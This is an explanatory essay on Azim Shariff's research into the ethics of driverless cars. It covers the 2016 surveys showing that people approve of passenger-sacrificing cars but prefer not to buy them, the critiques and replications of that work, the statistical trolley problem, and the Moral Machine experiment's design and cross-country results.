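# Azim Shariff on the Moral Machine and the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles

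## Why ask the public how a driverless car should crash

Azim Shariff is a psychologist at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. He has asked the public how a driverless car should act when someone will be harmed whatever it does. He did this work with Jean-François Bonnefon, a psychologist at the Toulouse School of Economics, and Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist who was then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A driverless car, which the researchers call an "autonomous vehicle" (AV), drives itself without human supervision.

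Two studies are central to this work. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reported six online surveys of US residents. Its main finding was that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but would rather not buy one. The Moral Machine, a website, later presented crash scenarios to anyone who visited it. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2018) analysed about 40 million choices made by the site's visitors from around the world.

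Shariff worked at the University of Oregon at the time of the first study, which drew on internal funds the university had given him, and had moved to British Columbia by the time of the second. According to the *Nature* paper's contribution statement, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan planned the research and designed the experiment with Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza of MIT. Awad and Dsouza built the website and collected the data. Of the three planners, only Shariff is also listed as analysing the data.

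### The trolley problem, with a car in it

The scenarios derive from a thought experiment that the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. Later philosophers added variations. In the best known, there is no second track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Both choices kill one person to save five, yet Roff (2018) notes in *The folly of trolleys* that most philosophers think it permissible to divert the trolley, while most laypeople think it wrong to push the man. The trolley problem is how to explain that difference.

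The trolley problem is easy to restate with a car. In a typical version, from Basl and Behrends's *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, a group of pedestrians runs into the street, and the car can avoid them only by turning and killing somebody on the sidewalk. Writers were making the comparison before Shariff and his colleagues ran their surveys. In *Here's a Terrible Idea*, Lin (2014) imagined a car that takes over the steering from its driver, saving several people and killing one. He thought the scenario plausible because some cars on sale could already brake or change lanes by themselves.

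Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan focused mostly on a version of the dilemma in which the car's passenger dies to save others. Unlike the person who diverts the trolley in Foot's case, the passenger's own life is at risk, and the passenger may also be the customer who buys the car.

### From unavoidable crashes to opinion polls

The case for asking the public starts with the claim that some crashes will happen however good the software is. Bonnefon and colleagues cited an estimate that driverless cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. In a few of the accidents that remain, every available path will hurt somebody. They accepted that such cases look unlikely on any given trip, but expected millions of cars to produce them sooner or later.

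A human driver in that position mostly just reacts, but a driverless car follows its software. The people who design that software therefore help decide who gets hurt, which is a moral decision. They make it in advance, with time to think, so they don't have a startled driver's excuse.

Awad and colleagues argued that even if ethicists agreed on a rule, their work would be useless if citizens disliked it and refused the cars. If the cars are safer than human drivers, refusing them would lead to more deaths. Public opinion therefore matters, and studying it is a job for psychologists. The 2016 paper had already explained that carmakers and regulators need rules that are consistent, do not cause outrage and do not put off buyers. These aims can conflict. A rule of saving the greatest number would have a car swerve into one passer-by to spare several pedestrians, and most people may approve.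 But the same rule would have the car kill its own passenger to spare several pedestrians, which would put off buyers. The authors expected such crashes, however rare, to weigh heavily on public opinion because they are so vivid.

The team told Libération (2017) that it wanted to use the survey to foresee swings of opinion and measure the danger they posed, not to make lawmakers follow the poll. Concern about public opinion has lasted. Milford, Malgir and colleagues, who interviewed 46 experts on driverless cars for *All things equal* (2025), start from existing evidence that the public remains sceptical about the ethics of collisions.

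### Whether cars face such choices at all

Critics have mostly attacked the argument's starting point, the picture of a car choosing between victims. In a paper for the Brookings Institution, Heather Roff says she thinks this picture gets the technology wrong. She expects driverless cars to rely on something like a "partially observed Markov decision process", a mathematical model for acting on incomplete information. The car's sensors have limited range, other objects block their view, and the scene has changed by the time the computer has processed the readings. The software therefore assigns probabilities to the states the road might be in and picks the action with the best expected reward, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. Then it takes new readings, revises the probabilities and picks again, many times over. On Roff's account, nothing in this process corresponds to the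 trolley case, where a person decides once and knows exactly what will follow. To get trolley behaviour from a learning system, engineers would have to train it on such crashes hundreds or thousands of times, and they would have to specify the right answer beforehand, even though that answer is what people disagree about.

Shariff and his co-authors conceded much of this in print. They wrote that the 2016 scenarios left out any uncertainty about outcomes. Their surveys had not covered harder cases, they noted, such as whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle when the car's passenger is more likely to survive than the motorcyclist. In the Moral Machine, the outcomes were again certain, and the car always identified the victims correctly, for example as children or adults. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but defended them as necessary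 to keep the experiment manageable.

The recognition assumption is the more troubling of the two. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, recalls the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving vehicle struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle in the street. The software had apparently switched between labelling her a vehicle, a person and an "other object", and software that can't consistently identify a person can't take account of anyone's age.

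People also answer differently when outcomes are uncertain. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) ran four experiments in which participants programmed a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most saved the five, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choices.

John Basl and Jeff Behrends also think that people misuse trolley cases, though not for Roff's reasons. They accept that driverless cars will end up in crashes where harm is unavoidable, and that a thought experiment can include uncertainty, for example by supposing that the switch works 80% of the time. Their objection is about how software learns. They imagine two programmers arguing over how much of the training data should consist of unavoidable crashes. One says that the car must do the right thing in such a crash. The other answers that these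 crashes will almost never happen, and that filling the data with them could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even cause more of them. If the second programmer is right, a team whose only aim is to save as many lives as possible should leave the crashes out of the data, even if the resulting car will, on rare occasions, hit five people where it could have hit one. This seems to me a harder objection than Roff's, because even if we grant that the crashes happen and that the numbers matter, we still can't infer how to design a car from the verdict on a crash.

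Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, objects to using thought experiments as tests. He grants that a car might, perhaps exceedingly rarely, face a trolley-like situation. But Foot was writing about abortion, and she used trolleys because readers have fewer settled feelings about them. In a thought experiment of this kind, a philosopher varies the situation until people's intuitions change, which helps to identify the feature that changed them. Such dilemmas are designed to have no correct answer. Researchers who score a machine by its answers to them are therefore making what LaCroix calls a category mistake, because they treat how closely the machine agrees with the average respondent as a measure of how ethical it is.

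That is a good objection to some of the ways others have used the Moral Machine data. It is much weaker against the early-warning argument, which depends only on facts about what people will accept. LaCroix himself concedes that survey data are the right tool for measuring social acceptability.

### The statistical trolley problem

Shariff and his co-authors have two replies to the charge that their dilemmas are unrealistic. The first, made by Awad and colleagues, is that society needs to agree beforehand on how to resolve such dilemmas, however rare they are. They observe that nobody knows how often human drivers face them, since the drivers who die cannot report it and the survivors may never have realised. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan make the same point in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, a short 2019 article in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, using the idea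 of "implicit ethical agents". These are machines designed to avoid bad outcomes but given no means of comparing them. Such a car tries not to crash, but it is "dumbfounded", in their word, when every path is likely to end in casualties.

I doubt that word fits a car that runs on learned software. Basl and Behrends point out that software that never saw an unavoidable crash in training will still do something when it meets one, though nobody will have picked what it does. So this reply holds in a weaker form than the authors give it. Leaving the rare case out is also a decision with victims, but it may be the right one, and a team could make it without writing any rule about whom to hit.

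The other, better reply is that driverless cars will constantly shift risk from some people to others, even though the researchers agreed that they will not often face life-or-death choices. Shariff gave the clearest version of this reply in an interview for Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018). He described a car with a truck on its right and a bicycle lane on its left. If the software always keeps slightly closer to the bicycles, the car is a little less likely to hit other vehicles and a little more likely to hit a cyclist. On nearly every trip nothing happens, but over millions or billions of trips, he said, "either more cyclists will die, or more passengers will die". He and his colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem.

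As an invented example, suppose a car with one passenger drives between a truck and a cyclist on a billion trips. In the middle of the lane, each trip has a one in 100 million chance of killing the passenger and the same chance of killing the cyclist, so about ten passengers and ten cyclists die. Now suppose the carmaker moves the car about 10 centimetres towards the bicycle lane, and passenger deaths fall to six while cyclist deaths rise to 13. Total deaths fall from 20 to 19, so the move is better if only the number of deaths matters. But three more cyclists die to save four passengers, and cyclists might reasonably ask who agreed to that. On any single trip, the chance of a death is about one in 50 million in either position, so no one on the road would notice a dilemma.

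The statistical trolley problem largely answers Roff's complaint, because it consists of exactly the probabilities and long sequences of small decisions that she said cars deal with. The *Nature* paper had already mentioned the more common situations in which harm is only possible and the car must still divide up the risk, so the idea was not invented in response to criticism. Rahwan made the point more bluntly in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, saying that people who dismiss the dilemmas as rare forget that the trolley problem is an abstraction, which stands for trade-offs such as where a car sits in its lane or how aggressively it overtakes.

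Engineers had already considered how a car should distribute risk. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent under which a car could move away from a large object, such as a truck, even if that brought it closer to a small car on the other side. The patent also covers the opposite policy of giving vulnerable road users more room. Other patents from Google and its successor Waymo describe a method that multiplies the probability of each bad event by a penalty for its size and adds up the results. It remains open who sets the penalties and how.

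People's answers to stark dilemmas do not carry over neatly to choices about risk. Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl think they carry over only if the dilemmas are read as statistical trolleys, and that even then the dilemmas leave out the fact that a real manoeuvre can make a crash more likely but less deadly. Anyone who wants to save the most lives prefers one certain death to two. They say it is less obvious that the same person must prefer a one-in-two risk of one death to a one-in-three risk of two. The first option has fewer expected deaths (a half against two-thirds), but expected deaths are only one way to rank risks.

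So Krügel and Uhl asked about risk directly. Participants in Germany saw a driverless car between two other road users and moved it left or right with a slider of 99 steps. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. People moved the car away from the vehicle with more occupants, by roughly two steps for each extra person, even though this made a collision more likely. They did much the same when imagining themselves inside the driverless car. Krügel and Uhl had not expected that, because people in the 2016 surveys strongly preferred to buy a car that protected them. It suggests that some of the selfishness in those surveys came from the certainty of death in the scenarios. The sample calls for a little caution, because only 1,807 of the 4,104 participants answered two control questions correctly and went on to the end, according to the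 2022 preprint. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, later put risk choices to almost 11,000 people in eight countries, and the vast majority again did not simply minimise the probability of an accident.

The statistical trolley problem therefore gives Shariff and his colleagues a good reason to ask the public how much risk passengers should bear for the sake of pedestrians and cyclists, and how much the number of people in danger should matter. Both questions concern structural features of a situation, which the software can act on if it can tell a truck from a bicycle.

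The Moral Machine also asked about personal features of the victims, such as age, sex, fitness and social status, and here the reply doesn't help. The software doesn't need to know whether a cyclist is a doctor to choose a lane position. A carmaker could shift risk away from children by having its cars slow down outside schools, but that is a rule about places and doesn't require ranking a child against her grandmother. Designers can stay neutral on age and status by leaving them out, but they can't stay neutral on lane position, because a car has to be somewhere in its lane and every position favours somebody.

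## The 2016 surveys: approving of a car one would not buy

Bonnefon and colleagues ran their six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. The samples ranged from 182 to 451 people. Every survey ended with an easy question about the scene, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and the researchers excluded participants who got it wrong, typically about 10%. They acknowledged that Mechanical Turk workers don't necessarily represent the US population.

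The surveys compared two kinds of car. A casualty-minimising car, which the paper calls "utilitarian", saves the greatest number of people even if it has to kill its own passenger. A passenger-protecting car saves its passenger whatever the harm to others.

In Study 1, 182 people considered a car that had to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median answer for the most moral way to program such cars was 85. Their median prediction of how the cars would really behave was 70, so they expected real cars to protect passengers somewhat more than they thought was moral.

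Study 2 (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. Approval rose with the number saved, so people were counting lives rather than simply siding with pedestrians. The preference for sacrifice was strong from about five lives upwards.

The gap between approving and buying first appeared in Study 3, in which 259 people imagined themselves in the car, alone or with somebody else. People rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a family member beside them, but the average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale (95% confidence interval 54 to 66). With a family member aboard, their median likelihood of buying the casualty-minimising car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for the passenger-protecting car. Even 50 is lukewarm, so some of the reluctance must have been about driverless cars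 in general, but that can't explain the difference between the two. Shariff told Motherboard that people recognised the moral thing to do but didn't like the idea of "putting themselves in a car that could decide to sacrifice them".

Study 4 is the neatest of the six because it separated the car people wanted for themselves from the one they wanted for everybody else. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among several algorithms, once for how moral each was, once for how comfortable they would be with it in other people's cars, and once for how likely they would be to buy it. An algorithm that killed the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase. An algorithm that killed a pedestrian to save ten scored significantly higher for purchase. Both algorithms kill one person to save ten, so buyers were put off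 by the passenger being the one killed.

### Why this is a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, though all would be better off if nobody did. The choice of car has this structure. Suppose a crash will kill either a car's one passenger or ten pedestrians, and a woman is equally likely to be any of the eleven. Her chance of dying is 1/11 (about 9%) if every car minimises casualties, since she dies only if she is the passenger, and 10/11 (about 91%) if every car protects its passenger. If she had to pick one rule for all cars, she would have them minimise casualties.

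But a buyer picks a rule for one car, her own. That choice makes a difference only when she is the passenger, because when she is on foot, the car coming towards her belongs to somebody else. Her chance of dying in such a crash therefore depends on two choices, and she controls only one of them:

| | Her car minimises casualties | Her car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Other cars minimise casualties | 1/11 | 0 |
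| Other cars protect their passengers | 1 | 10/11 |

In both rows, the passenger-protecting car lowers her risk by 1/11. Every other buyer can reason the same way, and if they all do, everyone faces a risk of 10/11 instead of 1/11. Bonnefon and colleagues compared this with parents who object to compulsory immunisation to reduce a perceived risk to their own child, even though this raises the risk to other children.

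The example depends on her being equally likely to be anyone in the crash. Somebody who is driven everywhere and hardly ever walks might be the passenger in more than half of the crashes that involve her, and she would be safer if every car protected its passenger. So a casualty-minimising rule would save lives overall, but it wouldn't necessarily make everybody safer.

### The case that regulation could cost lives

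A common solution to a social dilemma is a law that makes everyone cooperate. In Study 5, 376 people read about a human driver or a driverless car that could save one or ten pedestrians by sacrificing the person inside. They thought the sacrifice about equally moral whether a human or software was driving (median 70). They were more willing to see the law require it of software than of human drivers, but average support stayed below the midpoint in every version. Support was highest when software saved ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46.

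Study 6 measured how likely 393 people would be to buy a self-driving car with and without such a law. Participants imagined riding alone, with a family member or with their own child. The median likelihood was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a car that the government required to minimise casualties.

The authors concluded from this that a rule meant to save lives could increase deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. This would happen if driverless cars would have saved more lives during the delay than the rule saves while it is in force.

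Suppose, using invented numbers, that driverless cars would prevent 18,000 deaths a year once everyone used them, and that ten crashes a year would force a choice between one passenger and ten pedestrians. Passenger-protecting cars would kill 100 people in those crashes and casualty-minimising cars would kill ten, so a casualty-minimising rule would save 90 lives a year. If the rule delayed the switch to driverless cars by a year, 18,000 more people would die, and the rule would take 200 years to save that many. Over 30 years the rule would save 2,700 lives, which a delay of about eight weeks would cancel out.

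The numbers that make the rule look hopeless depend on several assumptions. The calculation assumes that driverless cars are already much safer than human drivers, that people who refuse to buy one keep driving themselves rather than take a bus, and that a drop from 59 to 21 on a survey slider would lead to a real delay in adoption. It also requires crashes that are rare enough for the rule to save few lives, yet frightening enough to keep many people from buying. That combination is odd but not absurd. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) cites later research in which consumers named this dilemma, however rare it may be, among the top issues that would decide whether they adopted a driverless car.

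Another, less obvious assumption is that only buyers can cause delay. If a city's residents learned that the cars on their streets would run over ten of them to save one passenger, they might try to ban the cars. A ban would also lead to deaths, and the six surveys didn't measure how likely one was.

### Do the answers hold up elsewhere?

The survey respondents did not actually buy cars. The authors called the gap between 59 and 21 "huge", but warned that it reflected public feeling when the issue was very new and might not last.

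The closest replication, Morita and Managi's *Causes of Social Dilemma* (2019), adapted Study 3 for a 2016 Japanese survey that produced 14,829 usable responses. The mean rating for the morality of sacrifice was 59.4. The mean likelihood of buying was 38.8 for the casualty-minimising car and 41.9 for the passenger-protecting one. The passenger-protecting car also rated higher in the United States, but the Japanese gap was only about three points. These means pool people who imagined riding alone with those who imagined company, so they aren't directly comparable with the American medians of 19 and 50. Individually, 36.7% of respondents leaned towards the passenger-protecting car, 32.3% leaned towards the casualty-minimising one, and 31% rated the two equally, more than half of them by giving both a zero.

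In 2017 Shariff and his co-authors had suggested a remedy: talk less about who dies in a given crash and more about how far driverless cars would cut accidents overall. Morita and Managi also found evidence against this remedy, though it is only a correlation. Japanese respondents who expected a large fall in accidents rated the sacrifice as more moral than sceptics did, yet they leaned further towards buying the passenger-protecting car.

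The results of a Chinese survey seem fairly close to the American ones, although respondents were no more willing to buy a passenger-protecting car than a casualty-minimising one. In *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, Sui (2023) asked 460 people about a car that could save five pedestrians by swerving. About 56% would design a casualty-minimising car but only 44% would buy one, a drop like that in the American surveys. Only 42% would buy a passenger-protecting car. By far the most popular option, which 77% would buy, was a hybrid that saves the greater number when only pedestrians are at risk but puts its owner first whenever the owner is in danger. In a choice between owner and pedestrians, the hybrid is therefore a passenger-protecting car. People seem to have disliked a car described in bluntly selfish terms but accepted the same treatment of its owner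 as part of a more considerate package.

### Seeing the crash from the pavement

In a 2017 commentary, Martin, Kusev and colleagues objected that participants had considered the crash only from a passenger's perspective, without being reminded that car buyers are also pedestrians. They also recommended asking what people would like others to buy, though Study 4 had included a similar question about other people's cars.

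Three of the critics, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), then ran the experiment, reported in *Autonomous Vehicles*. They gave 300 people an imaginary £50,000 to divide between the two cars. Those who imagined themselves as the passenger put about £10,000 less into the casualty-minimising car than into the other. Those who read that they could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians put about £30,000 more into that car than into the other. A second experiment with another 300 people gave much the same result.

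That is a very large effect, but it is harder to interpret. A woman who might be either inside the car or in front of it is choosing a rule that will apply to her in both positions, as a regulator does. A real buyer never gets that choice, because her own car is hardly ever the one about to hit her. The new wording removes the table's option of protecting herself while everyone else minimises casualties, and without that option there is no dilemma. So the experiments don't show that buyers would behave differently in a showroom, but they do suggest that Studies 5 and 6 underestimated how much support a law could win if its advocates reminded people that they are pedestrians too.

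Martin and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Huang and colleagues (2019) told participants they would have a one in ten chance of dying under a law requiring the car to swerve, and a nine in ten chance under the opposite law. When asked to answer purely out of self-interest, participants tended to choose the swerve, and their later moral judgements tended to favour it too.

### Did the researchers create the dilemma?

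The philosophers Heidi Furey and Scott Hill raise a more hostile objection. In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* (2020), they argue that there is no conflict between the moral car and the car people will buy. They say the conflict appears because the researchers showed people only cases in which saving the greater number seems right. Besides the large man on the bridge, they describe a trolley heading for five strangers, which a parent could divert only by killing her own four children. Most people think she may refuse. And if a car must hit one of two vehicles, it seems unfair to choose the one whose passenger is wearing a seatbelt just because he is more likely to survive. If morality isn't only a matter of counting lives, a moral car could be one that people want. Furey and Hill add that the project's popularity has frightened the public, and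 that the resulting delay will lead to deaths.

Their main target is the Moral Machine website, which opened in 2016. The surveys had already found the gap in 2015, so the website can't have caused it. The surveys also covered family. Participants in Study 3 imagined a relative beside them, and some in Study 6 imagined their own child, and they still rated the sacrifice as moral.

The case of the four children does show a weakness in the questions, though. Rating which action is "most moral" on a slider doesn't distinguish a duty from an act of heroism. Someone may admire a passenger who dies for ten strangers, think that nobody is obliged to do it, and consistently buy a car that protects its passengers. The social dilemma would remain even if no buyer felt guilty, because it arises from what each buyer gains.

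### Predicting behaviour around a technology that doesn't exist yet

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) count their own driverless-car studies among experiments on future technologies and list three threats to the validity of such work. People today may fail to imagine how they would feel and act as real users. The technology may turn out differently from the researchers' description. Society may also have changed by the time the technology arrives, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more accepting of care robots.

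All three apply to the 2016 surveys. The first is the familiar worry about hypothetical purchases, which more lifelike simulations, such as virtual reality, may reduce. The authors concede that such methods do little about the other two, for which they advise researchers to study technologies that are nearly ready and effects that will show up soon.

The same caution applies to a second obstacle to adoption that the team identified, one unrelated to sacrifice. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked Americans how safe a driverless car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept one that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did. People also demanded more safety from a driverless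 car than from a human taxi driver. In the last of the three studies, the researchers told some participants that people tend to think themselves better than average. Those participants lowered their opinion of their own driving and asked for less safety from human drivers, but their demands on driverless cars did not change significantly.

Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But allowing these cars on the road would save far fewer lives if the public won't ride in them.

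### Riders instead of buyers

The second of the three threats, that the technology would turn out differently, has partly come true. The surveys were about a car that a person buys, but fully driverless cars were still not available for purchase in 2025, according to Rahwan and colleagues. Companies have instead begun selling rides. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It has also begun to offer its most frequent riders a subscription at $29.99 a month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*).

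Ride counts show that plenty of people will get into a driverless car, but not whether they would still do so if the company announced that its cars would sacrifice them to save ten pedestrians. Still, refusing a ride is a smaller decision than refusing to buy a car, and people can reverse it the next day. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after getting in. A delay caused by frightened riders might therefore be shorter than one caused by frightened buyers.

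Hiring a car also changes the dilemma, because the company sets one policy for its whole fleet and the passenger doesn't choose the software. If a single company ran all the cars in a city, its customers would also be pedestrians among cars that followed the same rule, so the only outcomes left in the table would be 1/11 for everyone or 10/11 for everyone. A self-interested rider who spends enough time on foot would then want the fleet to minimise casualties. With several companies, each could again be tempted to win customers by promising to put passengers first, and the pedestrians who bear the risk aren't paying any of them.

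## The Moral Machine experiment: forty million choices

The 2016 surveys varied how many pedestrians were in danger and who was in the car, but participants learned almost nothing else about the victims. The results couldn't show whether people would want a car to treat a child differently from a pensioner, or to consider who was crossing against the lights. Shariff and his colleagues designed the Moral Machine to measure nine such preferences at once, in as many countries as possible.

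The site opened in English on 23 June 2016 and added nine more languages between November 2016 and March 2017. Visitors saw two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed, with the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In an example from Awad and colleagues, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing against the signal. Or it can swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred and went on to the next dilemma.

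Each session had 13 dilemmas. At the end, the site showed visitors which character they had spared most and which they had sacrificed most, compared their priorities with the average of previous users, and invited them to share the results on social media. From October 2016 it also offered an optional survey about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. By 20 December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million choices. Some people played again after seeing their results, which could have changed their answers, but the findings were much the same when the researchers counted only each person's first complete session.

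### Testing nine preferences at once

Each dilemma involved two groups of one to five characters. The 20 possible characters included a baby in a pushchair, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas tested species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each attribute. In these 12, the software also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random.

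The Moral Machine had about 26 million possible dilemmas. Awad and colleagues count 1,421,927 ways of filling the two groups to test the six attributes. Each could appear in 18 situations, which combine two arrangements of staying and swerving, three of passengers and pedestrians, and three of crossing signals.

An ordinary survey would need too many answers to test every combination of the nine attributes. Even if each attribute had only two values, there would be 512 combinations. Collecting 100 answers to each would take 51,200 answers per country, or almost 6.7 million for 130 countries. The researchers therefore used conjoint analysis, which varies many attributes at once and estimates from people's choices how much each one matters. It doesn't need a separate sample for every combination, because every answer to an age dilemma helps measure the effect of age, whatever else the dilemma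 includes. But one session contains only two dilemmas designed to test age, so measuring nine preferences separately in each country still takes a lot of visitors.

### What a score of 0.49 means

The researchers measured each preference by its average marginal component effect (AMCE), the difference an attribute makes to the probability of being spared, averaged over all the other attributes. The AMCE for age was 0.49.

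To see where such a number comes from, take all the dilemmas that set a younger group against an older one. In some of them the younger group is in the car, in others it is on the crossing, and so on. The software assigned those features at random, so on average they favour neither group, and any remaining difference in how often people spare the two groups must come from age. If people spare the younger group with probability *p*, they spare the older group with probability 1 − *p*, and the AMCE is the difference between the two:

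*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 = 0.49, so *p* = 0.745

People therefore spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time in dilemmas where the groups differed in age. These included dilemmas that set children against adults and adults against the elderly. The site later added a few dilemmas between groups of the same kind, which Awad and colleagues left out of the main results. They expected that giving these the same weight as the others would halve the effect, because age can't influence a choice between two groups of the same age.

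An AMCE doesn't show how many people hold a preference. Suppose 49% of people always save the young and the other 51% ignore age. The second group still saves the young in half of its dilemmas, so the young survive in 49% + 25.5% = 74.5% of cases, and the AMCE is 0.49. It would also be 0.49 if 74.5% of people always saved the young and everyone else always saved the old. Or everyone might lean towards the young but let some other consideration outweigh age in about a quarter of dilemmas. A government would want to know which of these three cases is true.

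This weakens an argument that the researchers made later. The site had no button for treating the two groups equally, but Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that people who wanted cars to ignore age could ignore it when they answered. If millions had done so, they argued, the preference for the young would have disappeared. Yet in the illustration 51% of the 2.3 million users, nearly 1.2 million people, ignore age and the AMCE is still 0.49. It falls to zero only if practically everyone ignores age or opposite preferences cancel out. A single session is also weak evidence about one person, because somebody who ignores age will save the younger group in both age dilemmas a quarter of the time.

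The problem becomes practical if someone wants to turn the averages into a rule. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer and colleagues (2023) question whether averaging people's preferences is a stable and fair way to combine them. They discuss alternatives, including methods based on the median and "randomized dictatorship", which follows the preferences of one person picked at random. The choice can matter a great deal. In the illustration, averaging produces a fairly strong preference for the young, while the median person has none.

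### What people preferred

Awad and colleagues published most of the nine averages only as bars in a chart, but *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists them as numbers. The last column shows each AMCE as a percentage, calculated in the same way as for age.

| Preference | AMCE | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
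| The young over the old | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Legal over illegal crossers | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| The fit over the large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues single out the first three as possible "building blocks" for discussions of machine ethics, whether or not policymakers endorse them. The status result comes only from comparing executives with homeless people.

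Oddly, about one choice in five saved pets and killed people. Some users may have been punishing pedestrians for crossing illegally, some may have misread the pictures, and some were probably playing around. Most effects were larger among users who opened the written description of the scene, which is some evidence of misreading. The figure of 0.51 for the preference for more lives may also understate how much people care about saving additional human beings. In those dilemmas the larger group contained the same characters as the smaller one plus some extras, which the software drew from the whole cast, so the additional "life" could be a cat or a criminal.

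The researchers also compared each character, when presented alone, with an ordinary adult. People were most inclined to spare the baby, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The criminal ranked between the dog and the cat. The probability of being spared was 0.15 higher for the girl than for an adult, and 0.16 lower for the cat.

Answers varied little with respondents' personal characteristics. Among the 492,921 users who completed the survey, none of the six characteristics changed any preference by as much as 0.1. For example, women favoured female characters more strongly than men did, but men favoured them too. Awad and colleagues concluded that these variations were "not essential information for policymakers". That conclusion is safe only for differences between groups. People might still disagree sharply about age, as in the illustration, as long as those who always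 save the young are about as common among men as among women, and among conservatives as among progressives.

### Three clusters of countries

The researchers then calculated the nine AMCEs separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They put the nine on a common scale and used an algorithm that starts with every country on its own and keeps merging the most similar groups. Three large clusters emerged:

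- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and several mainly Muslim countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, along with France and some places with historical ties to it.

The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and unusually strong preferences for women and for fit people. All three clusters had similar preferences for pedestrians and for people crossing legally.

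The clusters differ mainly in the strength of their preferences, and much less in the direction. Country averages for sparing the young mostly lie between about 0.4 and 0.6, so people saved the younger group in roughly 70% to 80% of age dilemmas almost everywhere. In the countries with the fewest participants, much of the difference could be due to chance. If 100 people each complete one session, they answer about 200 age dilemmas in total, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.12, more than half the width of the 0.4 to 0.6 range.

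The groups also match familiar cultural regions only roughly. Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine smaller clusters and compared them with the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on international surveys of values. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common region in their cluster. When no two clusters could be paired with the same region, the match fell to 54%. Both figures are far higher than random grouping would give, but some of the groupings are odd. For example, the small cluster that includes France also includes Mongolia, Hungary and Slovakia.

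Preferences also varied with known features of the countries. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Awad and colleagues report these correlations:

- More individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives (0.50) and for saving the young (0.43). The researchers connect the second result with the respect that collectivistic cultures give to older people.
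- Countries with a stronger rule of law were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally (0.30), as were richer countries (0.34).
- More unequal countries had a stronger preference for people of higher status (0.41).
- Countries where women have better prospects of health and survival had a stronger preference for saving women (0.29).
- The further a country was from the United States culturally, the more its nine preferences differed from American ones (0.49).

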